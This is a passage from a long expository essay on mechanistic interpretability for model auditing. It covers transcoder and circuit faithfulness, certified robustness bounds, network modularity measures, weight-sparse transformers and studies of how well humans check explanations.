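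The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The directions of the effects diverged gradually, but their sizes could become very different. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct activations better, were slightly worse at predicting directions and clearly worse at predicting sizes. An auditor who chose the replacement with the lowest reconstruction error could therefore get worse predictions of the effects of changes.

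The researchers suspect that fixing the rescaling factors caused much of the mismatch in size. The original model divides the stream by its overall size, so a large addition also increases the divisor, which partly shrinks the addition. With a fixed factor, the addition keeps its full size at every layer. If they are right, the original model dampens some changes that the replacement amplifies, and the measured growth reflects the method more than the model, though it is still a problem for anyone who relies on the method.

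Condition (b) therefore fails for this replacement model when the auditor wants to predict effects over many layers. The graphs are more useful for deciding which parts to test. When the researchers ranked pairs of features by influence in the graph, the ranking correlated at 0.72 with the effects of ablating one feature on the other in the original model. Some other tests provide weaker evidence because, as Lindsey and colleagues explain, their interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They put more weight on changes in the original model's output, such as from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

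Arora and colleagues avoid the transcoder's errors by working directly on neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did clearly worse than transcoders on their measures, even after they removed weak activations, so the two groups disagree about how practical it is to use neurons. Errors in the neurons' descriptions could still build up in the same way.

### What a small error can hide

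An explanation with a small total error can still miss the feature an auditor needs. In *Learned Feature Representations Are Biased by Complexity, Learning Order, Position, and More*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features and tried to give those features equal roles in the task. Features that were harder to compute accounted for less of the variance in the activations, even when the networks had learned all the features equally well.

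Suppose a simple feature moves the loan model's activations by 10 in either direction, and a complex one moves them by 1. If the two vary independently and equally often, the simple feature accounts for 99 per cent of the variance. A replacement that ignores the complex feature has a reconstruction error of 1 per cent, far below the 21.7 per cent for Haiku. But if a later layer multiplies the complex feature by 10, both features affect the score equally.

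This matters especially for nested reuse, because features that take several steps to compute are the most likely to be complex. The experiments used artificial tasks and don't show how large the effect is in language models. But the transcoders of 2025 were trained to minimise reconstruction error, so they have the same weakness. Researchers can reduce it by training a replacement to preserve the original model's output instead, so that a feature's effect on that output counts for more than its variance.

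### What paraphrases can do to an explanation

The averages above don't show how badly a replacement could fail on an unusual input. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for such failures in five small language models and tried to prove limits on how bad they could get. They paraphrased sentences from Wikipedia articles in three ways. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, a medium one replaces every content word before a chosen target word, and a major one is a rewrite of the sentence by another language model.

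They then compared the 20 most active features at the target word before and after an attack. Their measure divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one, so 1 means identical lists and 0 means no overlap. The table gives averages over each model's layers.

| Model | Replacement | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
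| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

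A value of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features stay on the list, and 0.13 means that fewer than 5 do. In the worst layer of GPT-2, about 2 stayed on it after a major paraphrase. An auditor who relied on the most active features could reach different conclusions about two sentences with the same meaning.

However, these figures also cover activations that may not come from any paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for all paraphrases of a sentence, noted the range of each entry, and searched the whole box defined by those ranges. If one paraphrase gives the activations (0, 1) and another gives (1, 0), the box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which the paraphrases might not produce. Their most striking example has the same limitation. They replaced "someone" with "somebody" in a request about how to "culture" a sample with laboratory equipment. The search found a point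 in the box where four biological features were no longer among the eight most active, but that point needn't correspond to either sentence.

Ladner and Althoff point out that the model itself changes its next-token prediction for 21 per cent of the minor paraphrases. If the model computes something different, a faithful replacement should show different features, so the changes in the table can't all count as errors in the replacement.

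### Certified faithfulness

Ladner and Althoff separate these two possibilities by comparing the replacement with the original on the same activations. They call a replacement $\delta$-equivalent to a layer on a set of activations $\mathcal{H}$ if no entry of its output is ever off by more than $\delta$. For a transcoder, this means that

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}.$$

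For a sparse autoencoder, which should reproduce its input, the condition is $\|h - \mathrm{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta$. The replacement is faithful if $\delta$ is small enough, but the definition gives no threshold.

A verifier treats the difference between the original block and its replacement as a network and calculates ranges that must contain every possible output of that network. These ranges give an upper limit on the worst error, and an attack that searches for inputs with large errors gives a lower limit.

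In all five models, the error was larger in later layers. For GPT-2, the attacks also found larger errors there, so the increase isn't just due to the verifier's conservative estimates. Some of it may reflect larger activations, since $\delta$ measures absolute error, not error relative to the size of the stream. Each test started from the original model's activations at that layer, so the increase doesn't come from errors accumulating across layers. In the bound above, the later $\varepsilon_\ell$ are larger, but fewer layers remain to amplify them.

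Training can reduce these errors. Ladner and Althoff retrained the sparse autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer with a penalty on the size of the range the verifier calculates, which made the certified bound about 90 per cent tighter. The average number of features active on the unchanged sentences fell from 74.4 to 13.9, and the autoencoder reconstructed those sentences slightly less well.

The improvement is large, but the guarantee is still weak, with a median certified error of about 50 after retraining. For the median test sentence, the box extends at most about 0.7 from its centre in any entry. A stand-in that always returned that centre would explain nothing and would fail on other sentences, but its error on this one would be at most about 0.7. The certified error is therefore far from useful. The autoencoder's true error may be much smaller than the verifier could prove.

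The guarantee for the features themselves is also weak, since only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active features provably stay on the list throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute much of this to the model's own sensitivity to paraphrases, because the retrained autoencoder follows the model more closely. The verifier may also undercount stable features, because a feature it can't certify may still stay on the list for every real paraphrase.

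They propose to extend the guarantees to a whole model by showing that every possible output of one block lies in the box they checked for the next block. This is how we showed that the tenfold tent map stays between 0 and 1. It hasn't worked for a language model yet. At GPT-2's sixth layer, for instance, the boxes they used were about five times too small. Larger boxes would let the blocks fit together but would also increase the certified errors.

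Even if this succeeded, the auditor could not conclude that a model contains no feature for the applicant's district. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that a faithful replacement may lack a separate feature for something the model represents, so the certificate could be valid even if the model represents the district and the list has no feature for it.

### Circuits with guarantees

Two other groups provided guarantees for circuits instead of replacement models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* certifies that a circuit's output stays within a fixed tolerance of the full network's output for every input in a small neighbourhood of chosen images. The researchers join the network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same image, then use a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

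They compared this with the usual method, which checks only sampled images. The tests used small vision networks for photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and images from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). Circuit size is the number of neurons for MNIST and the number of image filters for the others.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold in the whole neighbourhood | Average size, sampled and certified | Average time, sampled and certified |
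|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 seconds and 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 seconds and 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 seconds and 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits hold by construction. They are only slightly larger than the others, so a few missing components seem to account for many of the failures. This is encouraging for explanations of particular decisions, but the neighbourhoods are small and the verifiers don't yet scale to large language models.

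The same method can certify that the circuit still works when the activations outside it vary over a continuous range. Circuits found by setting those activations to zero or to their average passed this stricter test only 33 to 63 per cent of the time. Under certain conditions on the allowed ranges, certifying both properties together also guarantees monotonicity, so a search that removes components one at a time can't get stuck as it did in the toy network that computed $x_2$.

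The guarantee in *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) covers the search for a circuit, not how well the circuit matches the model. Researchers usually find a circuit from a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and changing a few of the examples can change the circuit. Anani and colleagues run the search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples. In their standard setting for images, each example has a 60 per cent chance of being left out of any given subset. They keep a component if it appears in the circuit more than 95 per cent of the time, with a margin for sampling error, and leave out components with mixed results.

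If $p$ is the probability of leaving out an example and $\tau$ is the required share of agreement, the decisions about components that pass the test stay the same for up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or replacements of examples, with 99.9 per cent confidence. The standard setting gives $r = 1$, so the guarantee covers a change to one photograph. The researchers reached 59 changes with larger sets of examples. At the same level of agreement, that would require leaving out about 99 per cent of the examples each time.

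This method works on larger networks because it needs no verifier. Anani and colleagues applied it to the image models ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16 and to GPT-2 Small. The method took about 2.4 times as long as a single search. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the certified circuit in GPT-2 Small used 12.9 per cent of the connections, compared with 30 per cent for the ordinary circuit, and both answered every test prompt correctly.

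The image results show why stability isn't the same as faithfulness. On a set of deliberately difficult photographs, ResNet-101 was right 7 per cent of the time, while its certified circuits were right 94 per cent of the time. The circuits and the model must therefore disagree on at least 87 per cent of the photographs, so the circuits can't explain what the model does with them, although the researchers present the result as a sign that the circuits capture the concept. The test is also lenient because it runs each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would get a perfect score on crocodiles.

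## Whether modular networks are easier to inspect

In a large language model, nearly every feature can influence nearly every later one, so small errors in an explanation can spread far. The network would be easier to inspect if it consisted of modules that an auditor could check one at a time. Researchers have measured to what extent ordinary networks divide into such modules, and have trained others to divide more cleanly.

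### What a module would have to be

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described this kind of structure in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between them are weak but not zero. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly across the building. We can therefore ignore the other rooms when studying one room over a few minutes, and over a day we need to know only the average temperature of each.

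In a deep network, successive layers correspond to the passing of time. Suppose the loan model has one group of features for income and another for address. At each layer, a value in either group is 99 per cent its own previous value and 1 per cent a value from the other group. After one layer, 1 per cent of what the income group represents comes from the address group. That share rises to about 9 per cent after ten layers and about 35 per cent after 60. The auditor could ignore the address group in a claim about a few layers, but not in one about the whole model.

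Even a weak connection can change a decision. Suppose the bank approves applicants who score at least 1. If the income group gives an applicant 0.99, a contribution of 0.02 from the address group gets her the loan. Unless the connection is absent, the auditor has to check what passes through it to confirm the regulator's claim that the model doesn't use postcode.

One strong connection may therefore hinder inspection less than many weak ones. Suppose the income group receives only one number from the address group, a value between 0 and 1 for the regional cost of living. If the auditor shows that the income group works properly for every value of that number, she doesn't need to know how the address group computes it. This is close to the definition of modularity that *NeurCAM* (2024) adopts from Murdoch and colleagues, which requires that a user can interpret a meaningful portion of the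 model's prediction process independently of the rest. The number of connections is only indirect evidence that a model meets this definition.

### Few connections and separate jobs

A network is structurally modular if its units divide into groups with few connections between them. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) defines modularity this way, as a property of connectivity patterns. A network is functionally modular if each group does one job.

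Groups of neurons can have few connections between them without doing separate jobs, and vice versa. A bank could train two separate networks on the same applications and average their scores. The two halves of the combined model would have no connections between them, but each would do the whole job, so an auditor would have two complete models to check. Two groups of neurons could also have many connections between them and still do separate jobs, if one group is always inactive when the other is in use.

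The auditor needs structural modularity to know which parts of a network she can ignore, and functional modularity to describe the rest briefly. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) cites toy experiments by Béna and Goodman in which built-in modules became specialised only when the structural modularity was extreme. If larger networks are similar, the auditor can infer little about what each module does from a moderate lack of connections between them.

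### Two ways to measure modularity

The best-known measure comes from the physicist Mark Newman and his colleague Michelle Girvan, who developed it for networks in general. It applies to a graph that somebody has already divided into groups:

$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{e_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $m$ is the number of edges in the graph, $e_c$ is the number of edges inside group $c$, and $d_c$ is the group's total degree, which is the number of edge ends attached to its members. The first term is the share of edges that lie inside the group. The second is the share expected if the edge ends were paired at random.

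Suppose two triangles are joined by one edge. There are seven edges, each triangle contains three of them, and each has a total degree of 7. So

$$Q = 2\left[\frac{3}{7} - \left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.36.$$

With three edges between the triangles, $m$ is 9 and each triangle has a total degree of 9, so $Q$ falls to about 0.17. To score a whole network, researchers look for the division that gives the highest $Q$. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) does this for neural networks, using the similarity between two units as the strength of the edge between them.

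The normalised cut measures what share of each group's connections leads out of it:

$$\mathrm{ncut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

$W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the edges between group $X_i$ and everything else, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the group's total degree, with each edge counted by its weight. A low value means that the network is modular. The triangles score about 0.29 (1/7 + 1/7) when one edge joins them and about 0.67 when three do. Dividing the score by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's total degree that leads out of the group, which is 14 per cent with one edge and 33 per cent with three.

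The two measures are closely related. *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) summarises a proof that optimising the normalised cut is equivalent to maximising a version of $Q$ that divides each group's contribution by the group's total degree.

### How modular trained networks are

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, applied the normalised cut to image classifiers. They treated each network as a graph, with neurons as points and the absolute values of the weights as edge strengths, and used a standard algorithm to divide it, usually into 12 clusters. Because a few large weights can make any network look clustered, they also measured copies of each network with the weights randomly shuffled within each layer.

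Their smaller networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. The researchers pruned some of these networks by removing the smallest 90 per cent of their weights. When they divided the pruned digit networks into ten clusters, all ten networks trained with dropout (randomly switching neurons off during training) were more modular than all 320 shuffled copies. The difference is statistically clear but not large. On average, 67 per cent of a cluster's connection weight led out of it, compared with 74 per cent in the shuffled copies. An auditor who inspected only one cluster would therefore miss about two thirds of the weight attached to its neurons.

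The results for other networks were mixed. Six large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were each more modular than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Most medium-sized networks trained on smaller photographs weren't, unless the researchers used both dropout and pruning. An earlier paper from the same project, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes trained networks as still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

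Filan and colleagues also showed networks two digits side by side and trained them to give the last digit of their sum. A network could use some neurons for the left digit and others for the right. These networks were more modular relative to their shuffled copies than networks that saw the same digit twice, but they were no more modular in absolute terms.

A normalised cut doesn't show whether a cluster does anything in particular. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether clusters in similar networks do, in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They split each cluster's neurons by layer and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group counts as important if removing it lowers accuracy more than removing a random group does. It counts as coherent if its neurons respond to related things, for example if a single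 artificial image can activate them all strongly.

More of the clusters were highly important than chance would produce, although the typical cluster was often no more important than a random group of neurons. Removing a cluster from VGG-16, a large image model, usually did more damage than removing random neurons, but in ResNet18 it did slightly less on average. The clusters were generally coherent when the researchers tested them with artificial images, but not when they looked at which classes of object the model recognised less well after a cluster was removed. A cluster did not, for instance, specialise in recognising dogs. We would expect this if the clusters compute features that many classes share, though the study doesn't test that explanation.

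Clusters based only on the weights did about as well as clusters based on activations, so an auditor could look for modules without any data. Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to choose groups for closer inspection. It doesn't identify what each group does or how the groups are related, so the auditor would still have to work that out.

Csordás and colleagues looked for modules by function. For each subtask, they learned a mask that marks the weights the subtask needs. If the masks for two subtasks hardly overlap, the network has separate parts for them, whatever its connections look like. They found this separation but no reuse. A network can therefore be modular by their measure even though an auditor who had checked addition in one portion of the data might have to check it again in another.

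### Why reuse lowers the score

Programs on a computer often share one library for handling dates. In a graph of which code uses which, the library is connected to all of those programs, so the graph doesn't divide neatly into groups. If each program had its own copy of the library, the graph would split into separate groups and its modularity score would rise. But a reviewer would then have to check every copy, and fixing an error in one would leave it in the others.

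The same thing happens with features. Suppose a graph has two triangles with no edge between them, plus one shared feature with an edge to all six corners. It has seven features and 12 edges. The best division puts the shared feature in one of the two groups and gives a $Q$ of about 0.22. If we copy the shared feature so that each triangle has its own, the graph has eight features and still 12 edges, but $Q$ rises to 0.50, although the auditor has one more feature to describe. With a hundred triangles, copying would add 99 features.

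A network can also have a high score even if nobody could read its modules. Suppose a network has two groups of 1,000 features each, with an edge between every pair of features in the same group and a single edge joining the groups. Its $Q$ is almost exactly 0.50, well above the 0.36 for the two triangles, but each group has 499,500 internal edges.

A modularity score is therefore a poor guide to how checkable a model is, though it does help to find boundaries. An auditor could set aside the features with high fan-out, check each once across the whole range of values it can receive, and then look for modules among the rest. This would work if condition (a) holds for the shared features, so that one description covers all their uses.

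### More modular weights, equally large circuits

Zhang tested directly whether more modular weights lead to simpler decisions. Zhang pruned vision transformers, which are transformers for images, and measured modularity as the gap between the normalised cut of the model and that of shuffled copies. In the main model, DeiT-III, this gap was 0.27 before pruning, 0.54 after removing 70 per cent of the weights, and 1.03 after removing 90 per cent.

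Zhang then looked for class circuits, which are small sets of nodes, such as neurons and attention components, that reproduce the model's decisions about one class of object when every other node stays at its average activation. The comparison covered 100 classes and used circuits that matched their own models equally well.

| Share of weights removed | Modularity gap | Average circuit, share of all nodes | Nodes common to nearly all circuits, relative to circuit size |
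|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 15.0% | 0.177 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 15.8% | 0.184 |
| 90% | 1.03 | 15.8% | 0.197 |

After pruning, the circuits were slightly larger and overlapped at least as much as before. Of the model's 74,160 nodes, an inspector would have to read about 11,000 for a single class before pruning and about 11,700 afterwards. The circuits contained three to nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

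Zhang has good evidence that the circuits were not artefacts of the search, which would have made their size mean little. After pruning 70 per cent of the weights without retraining, Zhang restored the removed weights inside one class's original circuit. This undid 93 per cent of the damage to the model's confidence in the right class, added up over all classes, whereas restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42 per cent. A more serious concern is that pruned models tolerate the averaging of nodes less well, which could make their circuits look larger than they are. When Zhang instead replaced the nodes outside the circuit with activations from other images, one pruned model still had larger circuits than the original, and another no longer differed from it in circuit size.

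### Training networks to divide

Pruning removes connections from a computation the network has already learned. Zhang suggests it may work better to impose the structure during training, so that the computation develops around it.

Filan and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In the first, they assigned each hidden neuron one of ten labels before training. They multiplied the starting weights between neurons with the same label by 4.6 and all the others by 0.6, which kept the average size the same. This made simple networks more modular with no loss of accuracy, but it had much less effect in convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time.

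In the second, they added a penalty that is large when the network is hard to divide. They tested it on small networks that classify digits, ten for each row of this table.

| Training | Weight leading out of a cluster | The same in shuffled copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 84% | 95.7% |
| Ordinary, then pruned | 59% | 62% | 93.4% |
| With penalty | 74% | 68% | 95.9% |
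| With penalty, then pruned | 46% | 53% | 89.6% |

The penalty raised the pruned networks' error rate from 6.6 to 10.4 per cent, a loss of accuracy the researchers describe as small. Without pruning, the penalty didn't reduce accuracy, but the networks were on average less modular than their shuffled copies. The penalty had apparently changed the sizes of the weights more than their arrangement. Only the networks with both the penalty and pruning were clearly more modular in the two respects, and even in those, almost half of a cluster's weight led out of it.

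Golechha and colleagues (2025) also trained convolutional networks for clusterability. According to Zhang, these networks had smaller circuits for each class, but their clusters were no more specialised for particular classes. An auditor would have less to read for each class, but could not match each class to its own cluster.

*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduces brain-inspired modular training, which gives each neuron a position in space and penalises long connections. Neurons in an ordinary layer have no positions, so reordering them along with their weights doesn't change the output or the usual training penalties. Liu and colleagues conjecture that this is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. Their method produced networks with visible structure on simple tasks, much simpler than language modelling. For example, the structure of a network that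 learned a symbolic formula showed how the formula was composed of simpler ones.

A penalty on connection length could also discourage reuse. Suppose a feature has two inputs and feeds ten neurons in each of ten distant groups. A single shared feature needs about 100 long connections, while ten copies, one in each group, need about 20, two for each copy's inputs. Training would favour the copies, and the inspector would have ten features to check instead of one. A limit on the number of connections encourages reuse instead, because every copy needs its own input weights.

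### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied a limit of this kind to language models. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when every node outside it was fixed at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by counting the connections (nonzero weights) between its nodes. At the same overall prediction error on code, circuits in the sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model.

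An inspector can follow every step of one circuit that determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early MLP layer computes two features from the opening mark. The first is active for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first feature to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

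Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. Because a long list dilutes the average, the researchers predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only one bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Auditors want results like this, because inspection revealed a failure on inputs that the tests had not covered.

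Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of comparable ability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both, but the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models to match the best ordinary ones. The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls the cost of training them "terrible" and says their main advantage is that the interactions between features are certain to be sparse. The connections in Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders, by contrast, were dense.

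A sparse model might serve as a replacement model for an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small translators that convert activations from one model to the other at each layer. When they changed the feature for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second example, with colons and line breaks, worked less well. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. An auditor would again have to show that the replacement is faithful.

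Zhang mentions an option that needs fewer resources. Yan and colleagues (2026) took trained models, rewrote their weights as products of sparse tables, and found smaller circuits that matched the models equally well.

### Small circuits that mislead

Searching for the smallest circuit can itself produce a wrong explanation. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar sparse models on simple children's stories. Circuits were usually smaller in the sparse models than in an ordinary one, as Gao and colleagues had found, but the difference was smaller on one of the three tasks.

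Drori then ran the search on a task the model doesn't do. In the real task, the model continues a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right answers were "is" for a man and "when" for a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task needed about ten nodes for a similar result, so circuit size did distinguish the real task from the nonsense one. But an auditor who found only the 30-node circuit could have concluded that the model has a mechanism for a rule it never follows.

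Some nodes also changed meaning when the search removed the others. One was active for men's names in the full model but for women's names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit. An inspector who labelled it from its behaviour in the circuit would have misdescribed its role in the full model.

In a third test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. All the examples used for the search contained one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs produced a circuit that did well on these examples. When both people had the same gender, many of those circuits were almost always wrong, while the full model was right 81 per cent of the time. Those circuits relied on the second person's gender, although the full model must have been using a better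 method.

Drori blames the search and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Drori's experiments also set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using averages may give more faithful circuits, but Drori found that those circuits needed about 100 nodes even to match a pronoun to a name. Some of the 16-fold reduction could therefore come from circuits that are smaller than the real mechanism. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with a stricter test of faithfulness.

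Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by examining one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". They then tested the rule by restoring the weight only in some places. The rule passed if restoring the weight where the rule applied undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25 per cent, and the rule covered no more than half of the text. It also had to pass reliably on ten new samples of text.

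| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly makes a difference here, since Drori's two models have the same design. The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. They also depend on a few neighbouring tokens, so a weight that matters whenever a sentence is about a person would fail the test even if it had a simple role. The figures may therefore be too low.

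Descriptions of individual weights can be more detailed than descriptions of whole neurons. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seems to detect numbers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found separate rules for its nine input weights, including some for numbers with one, two or three digits. An auditor who knew only the label "numbers" would not notice if one of those weights were wrong.

### Missing connections and absence claims

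A weight of zero needs no description because nothing passes through it. About 99 per cent of the weights in the first model in the table are zero. If 15 per cent of the rest have a reliable rule, only 0.85 per cent of all weights remain without one, so the account looks almost complete even though it leaves out 85 per cent of the nonzero weights.

Zeros are more useful for checking the regulator's claim. As the six-layer graph showed, the auditor could confirm the claim just by following connections, if she has found every feature for the applicant's district and none of them leads to the score.

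But sparse weights alone rarely leave a feature without a path to the output. If each feature feeds just five others at the next step, and these don't overlap, one feature can reach 390,625 others after eight steps. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels described in the bracket circuit have 283, and the parts left out of the description add another 1,217. To confine the district to one part of the model, the network also has to divide into groups with no connections between them, or with few enough for the auditor to check. A modular design would help most here, but the separation between groups would have to be exact, because even a weak connection can have an effect.

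### From smaller circuits to less work

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for how well a person can understand a model. They spent roughly one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, including the time to remove unnecessary nodes and test their descriptions with activation patching. They chose circuits that looked simple, and they do not report a comparable time for an ordinary model.

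Without that comparison, we can't tell how much time a 16-fold reduction in size saves. If the work grows in proportion to the number of connections, a circuit that takes one day to inspect in a sparse model would take 16 days in an ordinary one. If the inspector has to consider every pair of connections, it would take about 256 days. The saving might also be very small, if most of the day is spent working out what the task requires and designing tests.

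The share of weights that pass also depends partly on the skill of the inspector, here the language model that writes the rules. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried four language models, the share varied by up to about 30 percentage points and was higher with stronger ones. The sparse models came out ahead whichever language model wrote the rules.

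## What human and automated auditors manage to check

A circuit with one-sixteenth of the connections saves an auditor work only if she can follow the connections that remain. Condition (d) requires that the checker can hold the parts in mind. For human checkers, the strictest version of this condition is what the computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls simulatability, meaning that a person can work through the model's whole computation in a reasonable time.

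A person can sometimes work through a nested model by hand faster than one without nesting. Applying the tent map ten times takes ten easy steps for any one input, while a one-layer network for the same function has at least 1,023 units to work through. A weighted sum of 10,000 inputs has no nesting, but computing it by hand would take more than five hours at two seconds per multiplication.

Nobody can work through a large language model by hand, so researchers have instead tested whether people can predict a model's behaviour from an explanation of it, which is a weaker check. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), the language models wrote the explanations themselves. People read an explanation and judged whether it implied an answer to a new, related question. The explanation's precision is the share of these implied answers that match the model's actual output, so questions for which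 it implies no answer don't count. Suppose a loan model's explanation for a refusal is that it refuses anyone with three missed payments. A reader can predict what happens to other such applicants, but the explanation implies nothing about the rest. The explanation could therefore have perfect precision even if the model also refuses people because of their district.

### Rules for feeding aliens

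Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran the closest direct test of nested definitions on human readers, in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They gave people short lists of rules about which meals or medicines suit particular aliens, using aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each rule paired conditions, such as a calm alien or sunny weather, with kinds of food or drug.

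Participants did three tasks. In the simulation task, they chose a meal or medicine that fitted the rules. In the verification task, they checked whether a suggested meal or medicine fitted the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the suggestion was right.

The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often the same conditions recurred, and the number of intermediate concepts. An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once. In half of the questions about intermediate concepts, each concept had a name and a definition on a separate line. In the other half, the researchers wrote out the full combination wherever a rule used it. The table gives the estimated change in response time for correct answers.

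| Change to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 seconds | +1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each line's output | +1.6 seconds | +2.4 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | +5.9 seconds | +6.0 seconds |
| Concepts written out in full instead of named | −7.9 seconds | −13 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +0.9 seconds | +1.9 seconds |

The two effects that involve concepts are statistically clear for both meals and medicines. The effects of length are clear for only one, which is meals according to the paper's text, though its table of significance tests points to medicines. Repetition has no clear effect for either.

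Repeating a condition, a simple kind of fan-out, hardly slowed people down, but nested definitions did. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about nine. Writing the concepts out in full, which is unfolding on a small scale, made people faster. This counts against the argument that shared parts make checking easier, at least for human readers.

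But the experiment left little room for sharing to help. Each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, so there was little to copy. The argument for reuse also depends on people carrying over what they learn from one question to the next, and every question was about a different alien to discourage this. Deeper nesting would soon reverse the result. Unfolding the six-layer graph turns 60 features into 1,111,110. Reading them all at one second each would take nearly 13 days, whereas reading the original 60 at six seconds each would take six minutes. The experiment's timings aren't reliable that far outside its range, but the gap is so large that the exact timings hardly matter.

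Familiar concepts may also be easier to use than new ones. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Schmid and others, in which recognising a program's intermediate concepts sometimes helped people work out faster what it would do. They also mention that the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. An auditor might therefore find a feature for missed payments much easier to work with than one that combines a branch, an employer and the last digit of a telephone number.

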